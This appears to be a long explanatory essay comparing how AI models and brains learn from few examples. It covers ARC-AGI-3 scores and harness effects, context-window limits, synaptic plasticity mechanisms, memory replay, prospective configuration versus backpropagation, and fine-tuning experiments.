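$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Only actions that affect the game count, not thinking, running code or other internal steps, so the score measures real samples and leaves out imagined ones. Squaring penalizes wasted moves. If people need 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25 percent, and one that takes 100 would get 1 percent. In official tests, however, a model has to stop after five times the human baseline, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4 percent. The paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation both give the cap on the score as 1.15, but the formula printed in the paper squares the cap too, which would allow 1.32.

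Later levels also weigh more, with level 3 counting three times as much as level 1. Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 10 actions each. A model takes 10, 10, 20 and 20 actions on the first four and fails the fifth:

| Level | Weight | Actions | Level score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 0.25 | 1 |
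| 5 | 5 | failed | 0 | 0 |

The total is 4.75 out of 15, or 32 percent. Without the squaring it would be 43 percent. Missing the last level would limit the score to 67 percent, no matter how few actions the model took.

A score of 100 percent means that a player completed every level and was about as efficient overall as the median finisher. The average person scores lower, because each level's median excludes people who gave up on it. In ARC Prize's records for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42 percent) reached the end, and the rate for individual games ranges from 2 of 14 to 10 of 10. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on these games.

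### From under 1 percent to parity

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, the best commercial model on the semi-private set was Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.5 percent. Two months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent in July, and The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 had quadrupled the record to 30.2 percent.

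In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent for the model, using two different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. The standard harness is the same for every company, while a provider adapter uses memory features that the model's developer built for it.

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported on 18 November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize released its results for the year on 4 December. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with the adapter and 70.3 percent with the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads.

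| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The action counts are more informative than the scores. With the adapter and the most reasoning, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more action-efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. That is still true of programs that search by brute force, but once a language model had worked out how a game functioned, it usually played about as efficiently as a person.

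So for short, unfamiliar games, people no longer need fewer samples than machines, though the comparison is imperfect. The testers earned $5 for each game they finished and nothing extra for saving moves, so a person might press a key just to see what happened where a model would think for longer, although models aren't told how ARC Prize scores them either. Models also use a lot of computing to save moves. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

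### What a model keeps between moves

The gap between the two harnesses shows how much in-context learning depends on what stays in the context. Reasoning models write out private reasoning before they act. The standard harness discards this reasoning after each move and keeps only the model's visible reply, which can include notes. When OpenAI's researchers looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results, they found that it was working out each game again on every turn, because it could see its past moves but not the reasoning behind them.

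The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, a screen takes 4,096 characters, so the window fills after about 42 screens. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of one of the public games. By the end of such a level, a model could no longer see its beginning or any earlier level.

OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning from move to move and, when the conversation grew too long, summarised the history and continued from the summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. With the same weights, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. The public games are easier than the semi-private ones, so neither score is directly comparable to the model's 7.8 percent on the semi-private games.

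For GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning turned off than in the standard harness at maximum reasoning. Preserved private reasoning can't fully explain this gap, since with reasoning off there should be little to preserve. A better record of earlier play probably accounts for much of it.

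Oddly, with the standard harness, the low reasoning setting did worse than no reasoning. One possible reason is that a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, and the standard harness keeps visible replies but not private reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra took unusually dense notes. In one game it invented a shorthand, writing "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to record a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms. The notes were in effect a small world model of the game, which the model could use for planning instead of the raw screens.

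Which harness is fairer depends on the question. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should manage with the standard one, and a common interface makes companies' models comparable. Chollet told The Decoder that differing settings create "a potential parity issue", which he accepts if testers report the settings and the cost. For comparisons with people, though, the adapter seems the closer match, because human players remember their thoughts from one move to the next. Its drawback is that outsiders can't see the hidden reasoning.

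Other harnesses also give the model instructions for approaching the game. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games, up from 13.3, again with unchanged weights. For games that scored below 80, they ran the model again with more reasoning and kept the better result, which raised the total somewhat.

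This adds prior knowledge, much as EMPA's designers did, and it doesn't always transfer. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a harness from Duke University that was developed using three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game that the harness's designers had not seen, but stayed at 0 on another.

### How much pretraining contributes

Before these models played any game, pretraining had given them concepts such as walls, switches and keys, and further training had taught them to reason at length. Both kinds of training seem necessary. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, language models that only predict text, without step-by-step reasoning, still did poorly in March 2026 on the foundation's original 2019 puzzles, whose rules most people can find in about half a minute.

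The paper, from April, also argued that AI systems reason well only where they have plenty of knowledge of the subject and exact feedback, whereas human reasoning doesn't depend on these conditions. GPT-6 Astra's results five months later make that claim harder to defend, at least for small closed worlds, because the games have new mechanics and give players almost no feedback except when a level is complete.

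Practice on similar material may still have helped. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on its older grid puzzles, the model used the right colour for each number in its reasoning although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour, so its training data must have included such puzzles. A developer can also have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles and then train on the solutions. To limit this, ARC Prize gave its private games different mechanics from the public ones. But the format has been public since 2025, and testers who access a model through its developer's interface can't see what it was trained on.

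The annual competition gives a partial check, because entrants run open models on limited hardware with no internet connection. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard in nine hours on one graphics processor. It learned each test game only from its context and from files it wrote, without any training of its weights on those games. However, one of Frieder's submissions to the ARC-AGI-3 competition switched after six hours to a version of the model that had been trained with reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the results to many separate improvements. Other entrants update their models' weights during the test, a method called test-time training.

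In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. The best model scored 45.8 when translating into Kalamang, on a scale that measures overlap with a reference translation. A person who learned from the same materials scored 57. A year later, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose context window could hold the whole book, did about as well as that person.

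The model did learn something new from one book, but it already knew many other languages, and the human result comes from one learner. Seth Aycock and colleagues found in 2024 that nearly all the benefit came from the book's translated example sentences and little from its grammar explanations. A human student would normally expect to need both.

### Where learning in context runs out

The clearest limit is the size of the context window. Summaries free up space but lose detail, and dropping old messages loses more. Tufa Labs, which later won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 percent, built an agent that keeps playing indefinitely by deleting its oldest messages, according to ARC Prize. The agent retains a fact from the first level only if it happens to repeat it. Frieder's agents instead save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to files. This works for anything a model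 can put into words or code, but the model has to load a file back into its context window to use it.

The second limit is that what the model learns in context is lost when the session ends. After 135 games, a model with fixed weights is the same as it was before the first, and if it plays one of them again without its notes, it has to rediscover the rules. People retain some of what they learn even from short practice, like the volunteers who adapted faster when a sideways force returned.

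Skills that take months to learn are harder to judge, because ARC-AGI-3 can't test them. Its games are small and deterministic, have fixed goals, and take people minutes. Players of the aim-training program, by contrast, were still improving after 100 days.

The gains from adding examples to the context may slow as their number grows. In 2024, Cem Anil and colleagues at Anthropic measured how a model's predictions improved with more examples, and on several tasks the loss fell roughly as a power law. Under a power law, if going from 10 to 20 examples cuts the loss by a fifth, so does going from 1,000 to 2,000. The same proportional improvement then takes 1,000 more examples instead of 10, and the context window eventually fills up.

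Diminishing returns alone don't show that context is a worse place than the weights to store a deep skill, because learning in the weights has them too. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2024 that putting hundreds or thousands of examples in the context could match fine-tuning on some tasks, including translation into languages with little written text. On some problem-solving tasks, accuracy rose with more examples but fell past a certain number.

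## How brains change connections while they work

A language model with fixed weights loses what it learned about a game when the session ends. People keep some of what they learn, so their brains must change in a lasting way. To explain why people need few examples, this change would have to happen after one or a few events, while the person is still working on the task.

Keeping something in mind for a few minutes doesn't require a lasting change, because nerve cells can keep firing. The psychologist Brenda Milner described how H.M., the patient who could not form new memories of events, remembered the number 584 for at least 15 minutes by constantly doing sums with its digits. A minute or so after he stopped, he had forgotten both the number and the sums. His brain activity held the number much as a transformer's activations hold the text in its context window.

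### Connections that depend on timing

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that if one cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them strengthens. The simplest version of this Hebbian rule is

$$\Delta w = \eta\, x\, y$$

where $x$ is the activity of the sending cell, $y$ is the activity of the receiving cell and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. If either cell is silent, nothing changes. The rule has no loss to reduce, and each synapse needs only information that is available at that synapse. Some researchers have added modules based on such rules to transformers.

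Later experiments showed that a connection strengthens if the sending cell fires a few milliseconds before the receiving cell and weakens if it fires just after. Brzosko, Schultz and Paulsen (2015), in *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine*, paired the firing of two cells in the mouse hippocampus 100 times. The connection grew to 182 percent of its original strength when the sending cell fired 10 milliseconds before the receiving cell, and shrank to 61 percent when it fired 20 milliseconds after.

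Spike-timing rules poorly explain learning from a single event. They need dozens of repetitions and link only events milliseconds apart, whereas *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain* notes that natural behaviour unfolds over seconds to minutes. For example, a child who grabs a hot pan has usually finished the movement before the pain arrives.

### A signal that arrives afterward

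One solution is for a synapse to keep a temporary record of recent activity. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, review the evidence for such a record, called an eligibility trace. When two connected cells are active together, they set a chemical flag at the synapse. The flag does not change the strength of the connection and fades by itself. The connection changes only if another signal arrives before the flag has gone. This signal, known as the third factor, may be a chemical such as dopamine, which many cells release when a reward is better than expected. Slightly simplified, the two steps are

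$$\frac{de}{dt} = \eta\, x\, y - \frac{e}{\tau} \qquad\qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = e\, M(t)$$

where $e$ is the flag, $\tau$ is the time it takes to fade to 37 percent of its starting value, and $M$ is the third factor. If $M$ is zero, the weight stays the same however active the cells were.

Gerstner and colleagues use a baby reaching for a bottle of milk to show why the flag has to fade at the right speed. Suppose the baby reaches three times, one second apart, and gets the milk on the third attempt. If $\tau$ is one second, the flag from the second attempt has faded to 37 percent when the milk arrives and the flag from the first to 14 percent, so the successful movement gets most of the credit. If $\tau$ is ten seconds, those flags are still at 90 and 82 percent, and the failed attempts get almost as much credit as the successful one. If $\tau$ is a tenth of a second and the milk arrives a second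 after the movement, the flag has almost vanished before the connection can be strengthened. Theorists therefore predicted that flags for simple actions would last between 0.2 and 2 seconds.

Sho Yagishita and colleagues tested this in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps select actions. They activated the cells on both sides of a synapse together ten times within a second, and varied when they triggered a release of dopamine. After 15 rounds, the synapse had grown if the dopamine came during the activity or up to a second later. Dopamine that came about a second before the activity began, or four seconds after it ended, had no effect.

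Flags last longer in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Kaiwen He and colleagues found that in slices of cortex, noradrenaline could strengthen a connection up to 5 seconds after the activity, but not 10 seconds after. Serotonin could weaken one up to 2.5 seconds after, but not 5.

Because the third factor multiplies the change, a brain can alter its connections a lot after an important or surprising event and almost not at all after a routine one. In artificial networks, engineers usually set the size of the training steps in advance. But the experiments with dopamine and noradrenaline still took 15 to 40 rounds, so they show how a brain can link events a few seconds apart, not that it can learn from a single event.

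A strengthened connection can fade. According to Gerstner and colleagues, activity also tags a synapse for about an hour. The cell has to make new proteins to keep the change for longer, and signals such as dopamine help to trigger their production.

### A place response after one lap

Place cells in the hippocampus fire mainly when an animal is in a particular location. In 2017, researchers watched 27 cells develop this response in mice running laps on a treadmill. None of the cells had responded to any location for at least five minutes before each produced a plateau potential, an unusually long electrical discharge that begins in the cell's branches and lasts a few tenths of a second. Seven cells did this naturally, and the researchers triggered it in the other 20 by injecting current. On later laps, each cell responded around the place where the discharge had happened. The seven cells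 needed natural discharges on only 1.4 laps on average, and the researchers triggered discharges in the others on about five laps.

The discharge strengthened connections from cells that were active several seconds before or after it, most of which had not helped to make the receiving cell fire. A rule limited to milliseconds could not have produced this. A mouse running at 20 centimetres a second covers one metre in five seconds, and one running twice as fast covers two metres. If the rule works over seconds, the response should therefore cover more of the track when the mouse runs faster during the discharge, and it did. Running speed on later laps made no difference.

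The researchers also reproduced the effect in slices of hippocampus, where five pairings roughly tripled the strength of a connection for the rest of the recording, up to an hour. In living mice, a drug that blocks one kind of calcium channel cut the new place response from 6.2 to 1.3 millivolts, although the comparison included only 11 cells. The researchers named the process behavioural-timescale synaptic plasticity.

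| Process | Longest gap it bridged | Repetitions in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Spike timing in the hippocampus | tens of milliseconds | 100 |
| Flag and dopamine in the striatum | about 1 second | 15 rounds of ten pairings |
| Flag and noradrenaline in the cortex | 5 seconds | 40 |
| Flag and serotonin in the cortex | 2.5 seconds | 40 |
| Plateau potential in the hippocampus | nearly 4 seconds before, over 2 seconds after | 1 to 5 |

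Cells can also come to respond to things other than places. In *Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations consistent with behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity*, researchers used light to trigger similar events in single cells of mice that were learning a task with smells, and the cells then began to respond to a smell. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* reports that the rule can weaken connections as well as strengthen them, depending on how strong they already are and when they were active.

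According to *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)*, input from the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring region, triggers the discharge that determines which cells learn, and the timing of this input is close to random. The model stores a memory after one exposure even though each synapse can be only weak or strong, which makes every change as large as possible. Gradient descent instead learns through many tiny changes to connections that all examples share. Storing each memory in a somewhat different set of cells allows large changes with less risk of overwriting older memories.

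*Formation of an expanding memory representation in the hippocampus* found that some of a mouse's place cells kept their responses from day to day while others soon lost them. Even the lasting responses seemed to form again each day through the same process. If so, some other record must help to rebuild them. *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* points out that it is also unclear whether the process operates outside CA1, the part of the hippocampus where researchers discovered it.

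### One encounter with sticky tape

The striatum can also learn from one brief event, through a different mechanism. Piette, Hubert and colleagues (2026), in *Striatal endocannabinoids drive one-shot learning*, let mice explore an arena with a loose piece of sticky tape on the floor. The mice walked into the tape, got stuck and pulled it off. A day or more later, they returned to an arena with a new piece in a different spot. In the first session, 71 percent of the 56 mice touched the tape within 15 seconds, but only 29 percent did in the second. Tape that wasn't sticky produced no such change.

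Contacts shorter than five seconds worked about as well as longer ones, and mice still avoided the tape a month later. Signals from the cortex affected the striatum more strongly a day after the encounter, and the connection stayed stronger for at least 48 hours, but only in mice that got rid of the tape within about 20 seconds. Blocking the endocannabinoid system, which uses molecules similar to those in cannabis and can strengthen connections after only a few spikes, impaired one-shot learning.

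This is good evidence that a single brief experience can cause a lasting change, because Piette and colleagues measured both the behaviour and the connection, then interfered with the mechanism. But mice that struggled with the tape for longer learned to avoid it without any measured strengthening of the connection, so the brain has other ways to learn the same thing. The researchers also excluded the 24 percent of mice that already avoided the tape on their first approach. And learning to avoid an object is much simpler than learning the rules of a game.

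### Fast storage alongside slow learning

If one event can change connections strongly, a brain needs some way to protect what it already knows. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed that the brain has two learning systems, one fast and one slow. The hippocampus stores a new experience quickly, then helps the cortex reproduce it many times, and each time the cortex's connections change a little. This would explain why damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas disrupts recent memories but spares old ones, which by then depend on many small changes in the cortex. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) trace parts of the theory to earlier work by David Marr.

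McClelland and colleagues trained a network on facts about plants and animals, such as which can fly and which can swim. They then taught it about penguins, which are birds but swim instead of flying. When they trained it on penguins alone, it picked up the new facts quickly but lost much of what it had learned about other animals. When they mixed penguins in with the old examples, it learned more slowly and kept its earlier learning. The cortex could therefore learn slowly for the same reason that engineers keep a network's training steps small, which is to avoid overwriting what was learned before.

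*An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words* describes a network that learns to recognise spoken words gradually, from a large body of speech. Teaching it a new word quickly would overwrite other words stored in the same weights. People can learn some aspects of a new word quickly without forgetting old ones, which suggests that the gradual network needs to work alongside a system that learns faster.

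*Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* notes that the cortex can take in new memories rapidly when they fit a schema, a framework of existing knowledge. Dorothy Tse, Richard Morris and colleagues demonstrated this in 2007 with rats that had learned over several weeks which flavour of food went with which place in an arena. The rats then learned two new pairs in a single trial and still remembered them after the researchers damaged the hippocampus 48 hours later. Besides reducing the number of rules a learner must consider, prior knowledge can therefore speed up the move of new memories into long-term storage.

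If McClelland and colleagues are right, playing an unfamiliar game for ten minutes probably stores particular events in the hippocampus but changes the cortex much less. These stored memories resemble the notes that some ARC-AGI-3 agents save to files. Both outlast the activity that produced them, and both help only if the learner retrieves the right one. H.M.'s improvement at tracing a star in a mirror shows that people can learn motor skills without this kind of hippocampal storage.

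### Replay and sleep

The brain can reproduce an experience without going through it again. During rest and sleep, groups of cells in a rat's hippocampus fire in the same order as they did on an earlier run. Researchers call this replay. Most of it happens during ripples, which are brief bursts of very fast electrical waves. According to *Electrical Synapses Contribute to Sleep‐Dependent Declarative Memory Retention*, replay runs five to ten times faster than the original experience, so a 30-second walk takes three to six seconds to replay.

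The speed of replay puts a rough limit on how many imagined samples it can provide. If one stream of replay ran at ten times normal speed through eight hours of sleep without a break, it would cover 80 hours of experience, or five waking days. The brain would then have only about five times as much experience to learn from, whereas EfficientZero V2 imagines 32 situations for each decision. The real figure for one stream would be lower, because ripples take up only a small part of the night, but several groups of cells could replay different experiences at once.

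*Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* describes experiments in which disrupting ripples while rodents slept after training made the animals much worse at remembering places. *A cortical–hippocampal communication undergoes rebalancing after new learning* adds that enhancing ripples improves memory, and that memories take days, weeks or longer to settle. Suppressing ripples may leave some replay intact, because Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, found that rats' brains can replay routes without ripples.

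It is less clear what people's brains replay. The sleep review describes recordings in which groups of cells in the human hippocampus repeated waking sequences at high speed, and stronger replay predicted better memory the next day. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* studied concept neurons, which respond to a particular person or thing. These neurons became active again during sleep, but their activity reflected the contents of a remembered event and not the order in which things happened.

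Sleep can help explain why people need less practice when they return to a task, as they did when a force pushed their hand sideways for a second time. Sleep can't explain how someone solves a puzzle within a few minutes, because that learning is over before the person goes to bed.

### Settling on an answer before changing the weights

Fast changes and replay don't explain how a brain selects which connections to change. Working out which parts of a system caused an error is called the credit assignment problem. A burst of dopamine sends the same signal to a great many synapses, whereas gradient descent gives each weight in a network its own correction. An algorithm called backpropagation makes this possible by working backward from the error at the output, layer by layer, to calculate how much each weight contributed to it.

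In backpropagation, a network's weights change first, and its activity changes as a result. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) propose in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that brains use the opposite order, which they call prospective configuration. After feedback, a network first settles into the activity that would have produced the right answer. Its weights then change so that it will produce that activity by itself next time.

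In one example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because it has hurt its ear. It should stop expecting the sound and keep expecting the smell.

A network with one input, one hidden unit and two outputs is enough to show the difference. The input is 1 when the bear sees the river. It drives the hidden unit $h$, which drives the outputs "smell" and "sound". All three weights start at 1, so the network predicts 1 for both outputs, but the correct values are 1 for smell and 0 for sound.

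Prospective configuration fixes the input and both outputs at their correct values and lets $h$ move until the prediction errors are as small as possible. It minimises

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}(h-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-h)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0-h)^2$$

The first term is the gap between $h$ and the value the input predicts for it. The other two are the gaps between the correct outputs and the values $h$ predicts for them. The sum is smallest when $3h - 2 = 0$, so $h$ settles at 2/3.

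Each weight then changes by the learning rate times the error at its receiving end times the activity at its sending end. This is a Hebbian rule with an error in place of the receiving cell's activity. With a learning rate of 0.5:

- The input predicted 1 for $h$, which settled at 2/3, so the error is −1/3. The weight from the input falls by 1/6, to 0.83.
- $h$ predicted 2/3 for smell, and the right answer was 1, so the error is +1/3. The weight to smell rises by 1/9, to 1.11.
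- $h$ predicted 2/3 for sound, and the right answer was 0, so the error is −2/3. The weight to sound falls by 2/9, to 0.78.

The next time the bear sees the river, $h$ will be 0.83, so the network will predict $0.83 \times 1.11 = 0.93$ for smell and $0.83 \times 0.78 = 0.65$ for sound.

Backpropagation starts from the original predictions, where smell has no error, so it leaves the weight to smell alone. It lowers the weight to sound and the weight from the input by equal amounts, and lowering the input weight reduces both predictions. A fair comparison needs a learning rate that brings sound to the same 0.65, which is about 0.195:

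| | Before | Prospective configuration | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from input to $h$ | 1 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Weight from $h$ to smell | 1 | 1.11 | 1 |
| Weight from $h$ to sound | 1 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Next prediction of sound | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Next prediction of smell | 1 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

For the same progress on sound, the prediction of smell drops 19 points under backpropagation and 7 under prospective configuration. If the bear keeps returning to the silent river and both networks keep these learning rates, the prediction of smell falls to 0.76 under backpropagation before it recovers, but never below 0.91 under prospective configuration.

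The advantage comes from $h$ dropping before the weights change. The drop creates an error at the smell output, and the weight from $h$ to smell grows to compensate. This does less damage to existing knowledge, so the learner can take larger steps and needs fewer samples.

### Simulations and human data

Song and colleagues compared the two methods in networks that make the same predictions when they have the same weights, so any difference came from the learning rule. They also searched for the best learning rate for each method. The main task was sorting small pictures of clothing into ten categories.

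Prospective configuration learned faster than backpropagation in a network with 15 layers, and its lead grew with depth. It also did better when there were fewer pictures per category and when the weights changed after every picture. Backpropagation did much better when it could average over a batch of pictures, which an animal learning from one event at a time can't do. Prospective configuration forgot less when training alternated between two sets of categories. Its lead was particularly large when the researchers kept shuffling the meaning of half the outputs, so the network had to revise some of what it knew and keep the rest. It also did better on a harder set of colour photographs and on three simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

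Most of these networks were tiny, with 32 units in each hidden layer. Song and colleagues chose small networks because large ones classify more than 95 percent of the clothing pictures correctly with either rule. This made a difference easier to see, but it also means that the advantage on this task nearly disappears in a large network. Prospective configuration learns more from each sample but uses more computation, because the activity usually took about 60 steps to settle before each weight update. Song and colleagues point to later versions that are about as fast as backpropagation, and to analogue hardware that could make the settling much quicker.

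The researchers then tested whether the rule explains how people learn. In one experiment, 24 people moved a handle that pushed their hand one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. Later, the researchers occasionally paired the red background with the push that belonged to blue. Afterward, people's movements on the blue background had changed, even though the screen had been red when they felt that push. They seem to have inferred from the push that they were in the "blue" situation and updated what they knew about it.

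A small network trained by prospective configuration did the same. The push activated the hidden unit for "blue", and the weights from that unit then changed. Backpropagation did not change those weights, because the unit was inactive when the network made its prediction.

In the second experiment, 16 people chose between two options, one more likely to win money, and the better option occasionally switched. When people lost and then changed their choice, a brain signal that tracks expected reward went up. Losing on one option had apparently raised their estimate of the other. Prospective configuration reproduced this pattern, but backpropagation did not. Song and colleagues report a similar result for animals, which sometimes learn about a stimulus that isn't present when the feedback arrives.

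These fits make the idea plausible, but they are weaker evidence than they look. The small networks started with the right structure, a hidden unit for each situation, although larger networks without this structure also reproduced the handle experiment. Statistical models that infer the situation explicitly had already explained the same data. The experiments therefore support the claim that people infer the situation before they update their knowledge, but they don't show that synapses do it in this way.

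### The brain's learning rule is unknown

Other researchers still think the cortex does something close to backpropagation. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* proposes circuits of error-signalling cells that could do this, and lists the usual objections to the idea, such as the need for separate phases of predicting and learning. In its model, learning signals can affect a cell's activity weakly, which gives something like backpropagation, or strongly, which is closer to prospective configuration. The two theories may therefore describe extremes of the same process.

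A brain may also use several rules at once. UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* describes experiments in which William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama tracked individual synapses while mice learned a new behaviour. Synapses on a cell's upper branches strengthened when neighbouring synapses were active, while those on the same cell's lower branches strengthened when the cell itself fired. The researchers don't yet know what a cell gains from using different rules.

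No learning rule based on the brain has beaten backpropagation at the scale of a large language model. Developers train all the leading models with backpropagation, although they would benefit greatly from a rule that learned as well from a tenth of the data. The brain-based rules may be worse, or they may be too slow to test at that scale on today's chips, which suit backpropagation.

### Whether memory lies in synapses at all

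All these theories assume that learning changes the strength of synapses. The evidence includes place responses that a drug could weaken and strengthened connections in mice that had touched sticky tape. *Increased excitatory synapse size in hippocampal place cells compared to silent cells* reports that place cells have larger synapses than silent cells, though that finding alone doesn't show whether the larger synapses or the place responses came first.

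Other evidence fits less well. In 2015, Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues trained mice to fear a cage and then blocked production of the proteins that make stronger connections last. The mice no longer froze in the cage, and the cells that had been active during training lacked the usual strengthening. But when the researchers switched those cells on with light, the mice froze. Some part of the memory had survived without the stronger synapses, perhaps in the pattern of which cells were connected. *Electrical Synapses Contribute to Sleep‐Dependent Declarative Memory Retention* also cites an experiment in which sleep still benefited people's memory for facts and events despite drugs that block the main chemical signals behind Hebbian strengthening.

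Some researchers suspect that part of memory is stored inside the cell. Fredrik Johansson and colleagues found in 2014 that a single cell in the cerebellum, a region that helps to time movements, could learn how long to wait before pausing its firing, even when they stimulated its inputs directly with a uniform signal. The psychologist Randy Gallistel argues that a synapse's strength is a poor way to store a number such as a time interval, and that molecules within the cell are more likely to store it. *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* lists less radical candidates, such as changes in how easily a cell fires and in the shape of its branches, alongside changes in its synapses.

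The Carboncopies Foundation's *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules across dendritic compartments* (2025) announces a challenge to read any nontrivial memory from a static map of synapses alone. Success would show that the wiring holds enough information to recover at least that memory.

Even if memory turns out to lie partly inside cells, people could still be storing what they learn while they work, which a transformer with fixed weights doesn't do. But comparing the brain's 150 trillion synapses with the number of weights in a network would then leave out part of what a brain uses to remember.

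## Changing a transformer's weights with new experience

A transformer's weights don't change in ordinary use. To store new experience in them, its developer has to gather that experience into a training set and fine-tune the model in a separate run. Good results often take hundreds to thousands of examples, according to *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025).

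A few products keep training their models on live use. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes a model in the coding tool Cursor that predicts a programmer's next edit and learns from which suggestions people accept. It gets over 400 million requests a day, all serving one objective. Patel had seen no product whose model learns different things for different users, because one session has too little data to improve a model, though it may have plenty for a person to learn from.

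*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model with 7 billion weights learns facts by training on plain text. The text was a set of Wikipedia articles about natural disasters of 2025, about 200,000 tokens in all, that were not in its pretraining data. After training to predict the articles, the model answered 9 percent of questions about them fully correctly. With its original weights and the right article in its context window, it answered 91 percent fully correctly.

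A person who read 200,000 tokens once would also forget most of the details. To compare people with fine-tuned models, researchers need a set of facts small enough for both to learn completely.

### Five chess players

Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, taught 72 people and three language models an invented ranking of how well Einstein, Presley, Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy play chess. As in the experiment with eight ranked items, learners saw only neighbours in the ranking. They judged statements such as "X is better than Y" true or false and then saw the right answer. There were eight statements, one with "better" and one with "worse" for each of the four neighbouring pairs. People went through them 20 times, with arithmetic questions in between. The test covered all ten pairs in both orders, without feedback.

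Han and McClelland fine-tuned models with 67 to 70 billion weights on the same eight items for 75 rounds. In a separate condition, they left the weights unchanged and kept the earlier items and answers in the context window.

People took ten rounds on average to pass 90 percent, and fine-tuned models took 35, so the models needed 3.5 times as many answers (280 against 80). This gap is far smaller than the 250,000-fold gap in words, presumably because both learners already knew English and knew who Einstein was. It is also much smaller than Patel's estimate of the extra practice that models need for each new professional skill, though eight facts are much less to learn than a professional skill.

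The exact ratio means little, because the speed of fine-tuning depends on the step size, and Han and McClelland tried only a few settings. The models that learned in context passed 90 percent within two rounds, faster than people.

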